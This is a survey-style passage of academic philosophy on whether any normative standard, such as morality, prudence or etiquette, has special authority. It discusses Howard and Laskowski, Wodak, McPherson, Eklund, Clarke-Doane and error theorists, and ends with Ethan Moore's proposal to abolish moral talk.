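Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, think that the question in Sticky Situation has an answer and that explaining it requires no special kind of authority. They think such authority seems necessary because we picture each standard as a point of view from which people can weigh everything. Morality then gives more weight to other people's pain, and prudence to your own good. When two points of view conflict, a higher one seems necessary to settle the matter, like a supreme court hearing appeals from lower courts.

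Some philosophers prefer to start with a single collection of reasons that includes both moral and prudential ones. On their view, what you morally ought to do depends on the balance of the moral reasons, and what you ought to do, all things considered, depends on the balance of all the reasons. This last "ought" differs from the others only in that it takes every reason into account.

Etiquette and morality can both provide reasons without being equally important. Moral reasons usually matter so much more that the difference in degree feels like a difference in kind. Some reasons also apply only to certain people. For example, the mafia's code gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it.

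Howard and Laskowski say that drunk driving is worse than a bad chess move because it kills people, and they don't think it improves the explanation to add that the reasons against it are authoritative. They even find something immoral in the idea of authority. In their view, good people care about pain, pleasure and promises, and a person who cared most fundamentally about what was authoritative would be focused on the wrong thing.

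This is an attractive way to think about the donor. Her love of the opera and the children's lives are both reasons, and she has to work out which is stronger. It is less attractive in Kevin's case. Wodak objects that if standards differ only in the weight of the reasons they provide, the pimps' rules gave Kevin a weak reason to beat Lois. Howard and Laskowski can say that much stronger moral reasons outweighed it, but many people will think the rules gave him no reason at all.

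McPherson and Plunkett object that Lyra's treehouse rules can take all the facts into account too. Howard and Laskowski reply that a person who lets moral reasons into her deliberation is no longer asking only about the treehouse. They add that nobody has to consider whether galaxies rotate to work out whether jaywalking is legal.

The more serious problem is explaining what makes one weighing of the reasons correct. A pluralist can agree that there is a single set of considerations but point out that people can weigh them in many ways. The critic gives most weight to the child's life, the donor to the opera and a mafioso to loyalty. If "correct" means "the weighing that people ought to use", Baker can ask which "ought" is meant.

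Howard and Laskowski answer that "What should I do?" is an ordinary question, like "What is the capital of France?", so anyone whose weighing gives a different answer from the true one is just mistaken. But they assume that the question has a true answer, and they explicitly set aside pluralists, who deny it. Their argument may well persuade someone who already believes there is a true answer that she doesn't need authority as well, but it gives Baker little reason to believe there is one.

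### Real reasons and make-believe

Wodak thinks that sceptics have the explanation backwards. They treat etiquette as the simple case, ask what morality has in addition, and find no satisfactory answer. If someone suggests that morality gives people reasons, the sceptic points out that lawyers talk about legal reasons too. Wodak suggests that real reasons come first in the explanation and that at least some lesser standards are imitations, just as we have to know what a duck is before we can understand what makes a decoy fake.

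He compares these imitations to games of make-believe. Children in a wood might pretend that tree stumps are bears and make up rules that players must capture the bears by tying ropes around them and should keep away from loose ones. A child can sensibly say, "We have to capture the bears, but we don't *really* have to," just as we can say that Sherlock Holmes is a detective but not a real one. An adult who says she has to put the fork on the left, but doesn't really have to, may be taking the same attitude to etiquette.

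If Wodak is right, sceptics need the idea of a real "ought" to understand the imitations. He can also explain why one standard should win when standards conflict. If your hosts ask you to bring a heavy turkey for Thanksgiving, you can't satisfy them with a drawing of a one-ton turkey. Similarly, fictional reasons have no actual weight when someone is deciding what to do, so real ones win by default.

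Wodak recognises the obvious objection that people know they are pretending when they play at bears but don't usually feel that they are pretending when they follow etiquette. The law is an even harder case, because "She must declare her gift", said with the tax rules in mind, seems plainly true, and Kratzer's theory explains how it can be true without any pretence. Etiquette is also in force in Woods's sense, so a guest who calls it a fiction can still expect her hosts to blame her for being rude.

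The account also doesn't resolve Sticky Situation, where neither morality nor self-interest looks like a game. Knowing that real reasons beat fictional ones doesn't help someone who has real reasons on both sides. Wodak doesn't try to show that moral reasons are real, because he wants to establish only that authority is *possible*, so the donor could accept his account and still suspect that the impartial good gives only fictional reasons.

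### Choosing without being arbitrary

McPherson looks instead at what people are doing when they ask what they ought to do in Sticky Situation. You could toss a coin, simply pick morality, or walk away without deciding. If you ask what you ought to do, you are trying to avoid choosing arbitrarily, which is harder than it sounds. Zoe decides to follow prudence because doing so is always prudent. She overlooks the possibility that following morality is always moral, so her choice is still arbitrary. Yan lets etiquette decide, but he has no reason for picking etiquette.

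McPherson counts a choice as arbitrary if it depends on an arbitrary pick at any step, or if the person never considers a relevant conflict. The critic therefore makes Zoe's mistake if he tells the donor to follow the impartial good because doing so will produce more good, and the donor makes it too if she replies that she should follow her heart because her heart tells her to.

Many activities, such as chess, have their own standards of success, and McPherson uses this to define the overall "ought". You ought to do something, in the sense that settles the matter, if and only if success at choosing non-arbitrarily in your situation requires it. Success is different from using a correct method. Someone who makes two mistakes in adding 17 and 34 may still get 51 by luck, and she has then succeeded in finding the sum. In the same way, people can reason badly and still do what they ought to do.

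This gives McPherson an answer to Baker. Etiquette may require following etiquette, but the person in Sticky Situation isn't trying to be polite. If she is trying to choose non-arbitrarily, she should use the standard that determines whether she has succeeded. The account resembles Korsgaard's constitutivism, but McPherson doesn't claim that trying to choose non-arbitrarily is inescapable. The definition applies even to people who choose on impulse and don't mind being arbitrary, because it concerns what choosing non-arbitrarily would require in their situation.

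Such people may ask why they should care, and McPherson accepts that they may not. The definition also leaves open whether there is anything that people ought to do. A non-arbitrary choice might be impossible, just as a mathematician can look for the largest prime number but can't find it because there isn't one. McPherson is optimistic that there are things people ought to do but doesn't argue for this, since the aim is only to explain the concept.

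McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, raise a further difficulty for this account. Cases like Zoe's and Yan's leave the word "arbitrary" rather vague. People could make it precise in several ways that fit all the cases equally well, and each would produce a slightly different "ought".

There might then be several equally good notions of authority that sometimes conflict. They illustrate this with a version of a view held by Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who thought practical reason was divided between the general good and self-interest. In their version, what is best for everyone has authority in one sense, and what is best for the agent has authority in another, equally good sense. They don't claim that this is true, only that philosophers have neglected the possibility.

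McPherson argued earlier that if a choice between two versions of "non-arbitrary" is itself arbitrary, neither version is really non-arbitrary. That seems right, but it implies that if no version is better than all the others, nobody can choose non-arbitrarily, and the question in Sticky Situation has no answer after all.

Howard and Laskowski doubt that a good choice requires the concept of an overall "ought". A virtuous person desires each thing as strongly as she has reason to, so she can act on her strongest desire without being arbitrary and without asking what she ought to do. This may be true of perfectly virtuous people, but the donor is asking whether her love of the opera is in proportion to her reasons, and she can't find out by checking how strong it is.

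### A community with a different "ought"

Even if one of these accounts explains what is special about our most serious use of "ought", another community might use a different concept in the same way. Matti Eklund explores this possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). Members of this community would use their word to decide what to do, feel bad when they went against it, and criticise people who ignored it, as we do with "ought". But their word would apply to different actions, and it is unclear what would make our concept the privileged one.

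Clarke-Doane calls the other concept "ought-twin" and gives the example of killing one person to save five. Suppose that we ought to kill the one, but ought-twin not to. A community guided by "ought" and one guided by "ought-twin" could both know all the facts about both concepts, with neither mistaken, and still act differently. Saying that people ought to be guided by what they ought to do doesn't settle which concept to follow, because they also ought-twin to be guided by what they ought-twin to do. The case resembles Moral Twin Earth, but the problem doesn't depend on what anyone's words mean.

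Some realists hope that our concept is privileged because it marks a deeper division in reality, just as "gold" marks a deeper division than "shiny and yellow". Eklund replies with an example, which Clarke-Doane quotes, of two communities that apply the word "tasty" to different foods. The foods that one community likes all contain a certain chemical element. That community's use of "tasty" marks the deeper division, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

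Clarke-Doane argues that even if realists are right and we know all the moral facts, this knowledge doesn't settle what to do. He grants that we really ought to kill one person to save others, that it would be rational, and that we have most reason to do it. He thinks we would still have to decide whether to do what we ought to do or what we "ought-twin" to do, where ought-twin is an alternative to ought. Even without this alternative, we would have to decide whether to take what we ought to do into account at all. This differs from the familiar point that people can know what is right and feel no desire to do it.

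Clarke-Doane also suspects that moral knowledge isn't necessary for deciding what to do. A person deciding whether to help a drowning child needs to know that the child is drowning and that she can help, but not that helping would be good.

Howard and Laskowski reply that someone who wonders what to do is asking one particular question, and that rival concepts answer different questions. If your kitchen were on fire, you wouldn't be remotely tempted to tie your family to the table because the balance of "smeasons", a rival to reasons, favoured it. This is surely true, but it may show only which concept we already use. Howard and Laskowski also say that "what to do" may not express a normative concept at all. Clarke-Doane could welcome this, because it is then less obvious that a fact about what we ought to do would answer the question of what to do.

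Chappell's example of the grue emeralds suggests a better reply for realists. Somebody could invent a standard of "evidence-twin", on which everything we have observed supports the prediction that emeralds discovered in 2031 will be blue. Few of us would feel we had to choose between evidence and evidence-twin. If a rival standard doesn't make it optional to follow the evidence, perhaps a rival to "ought" doesn't make it optional to do what we ought. Clarke-Doane means his argument to apply to every kind of "ought", including those about belief, so he would probably accept the comparison and conclude that following the evidence is optional too. A reader who finds that incredible has some reason to think his argument proves too much.

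In his view, the only people who avoid the problem are expressivists who think that judging what you ought to do is deciding what to do. A decision ends in an intention, and since nobody can both kill the one and spare him, nothing is left to settle once you have decided. But this settles the donor's question only in the sense that she makes up her mind. Her critic and Caligula can both decide differently from her about what to do in her place.

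### What to say if nothing has authority

Baker doubts that talk of authority makes sense. Error theorists like Mackie and Joyce think that it makes sense but that nothing has authority, partly because facts with authority over everyone would be too strange to exist. To conclude that nothing is morally wrong, they must also assume that authority is essential to moral wrongness. Gerritsen identifies this assumption and disputes it.

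Baker considers a milder error theory about authority alone. Morality would still forbid murder, as the rules of chess forbid moving a knight diagonally, so people could still say that murder is wrong. They could also still argue about whether it is ever reasonable to act wrongly. But they would have to stop treating any standard as superior to the rest, because a standard can be superior only according to some standard. The critic could still call the donor's values wrong, and the donor could still ask why she should mind.

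Error theorists who think that all moral criticism is false have to decide whether to go on criticising. Philosophers call this the "now what" problem. In Veit's interview *How to abolish morality?* (2026), Ethan Moore, who is finishing a doctoral thesis on abolishing morality, points out that moral talk could be useful even if it is false, since a mistaken belief that theft is wrong might still stop people from stealing.

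Some error theorists would therefore keep their moral beliefs in daily life and save their doubts for philosophy. Joyce has proposed that people treat morality as a useful fiction. Mackie thought people could design a morality to suit their purposes, which is why he subtitled his book *Inventing Right and Wrong*. Gerritsen argues that treating morality as a fiction would have revolutionary practical implications.

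Moore would get rid of moral talk altogether, because he thinks it harms society and gets in the way of people's goals. In the second part of the interview, Veit's *Eliminating Morality* (2026), he says he would instead judge people's choices by instrumental rationality alone, whatever their ends are. He sees no grounds for faulting a man who spends his days counting blades of grass, if this fits the man's goals, makes him happy and leaves room for his relationships. If a friend were thinking of becoming a sumo wrestler, Moore would ask whether he cared about it enough to make all the sacrifices it would require. He wouldn't say that his friend ought not to care about it.

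When people disagree, Moore wants them to explain their goals and how they expect to achieve them. Often they will find that they have misunderstood each other or disagree only about the facts. If their goals are incompatible, they can negotiate or compete openly, as voters do in elections.

A critic who took this advice would show the donor GiveWell's figures and ask whether the opera matters that much to her. He might offer to match whatever she sends to Borno. If she still preferred the opera, he would accept that they want different things and look for another donor.

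The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended ideas such as natural rights as "conversation stoppers", useful for ending arguments that might otherwise never end. Moore replies in *Eliminating Morality* that calling something wrong rarely ends an argument, because people deny it or find excuses, as when criminals say that there was no victim or that the victim deserved it. He also cites *Virtuous Violence*, a book by Alan Fiske and Tage Rai, on how ideas of justice and desert have led people to commit terrible acts. He adds that people can refuse to discuss something without appealing to morality. He would refuse to debate burning the only copy of his thesis, just as he would refuse to debate torturing kittens for fun.

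These examples show that moral talk can do harm, but not that it does more harm than good. Moore himself says it restrains people, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the violence it has prevented. He also relies on a standard of his own, instrumental rationality. If no standard has authority, a man who defeats his own goals can ask why he should care about being instrumentally rational, just as the donor asks why she should care about the impartial good. Moore can reply that most people do want to achieve their goals, but then his advice applies only to people who do.

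The first opponent of slavery in a slave society would find his advice hard to use. She could describe what the slaves suffer and say she wants it to stop. Their owners may understand her and still want it to continue, and if the two sides simply compete, the owners will probably win. She would want to tell her neighbours that slavery is wrong whatever any of them want. The owners could also use moral language and call freeing their slaves theft.
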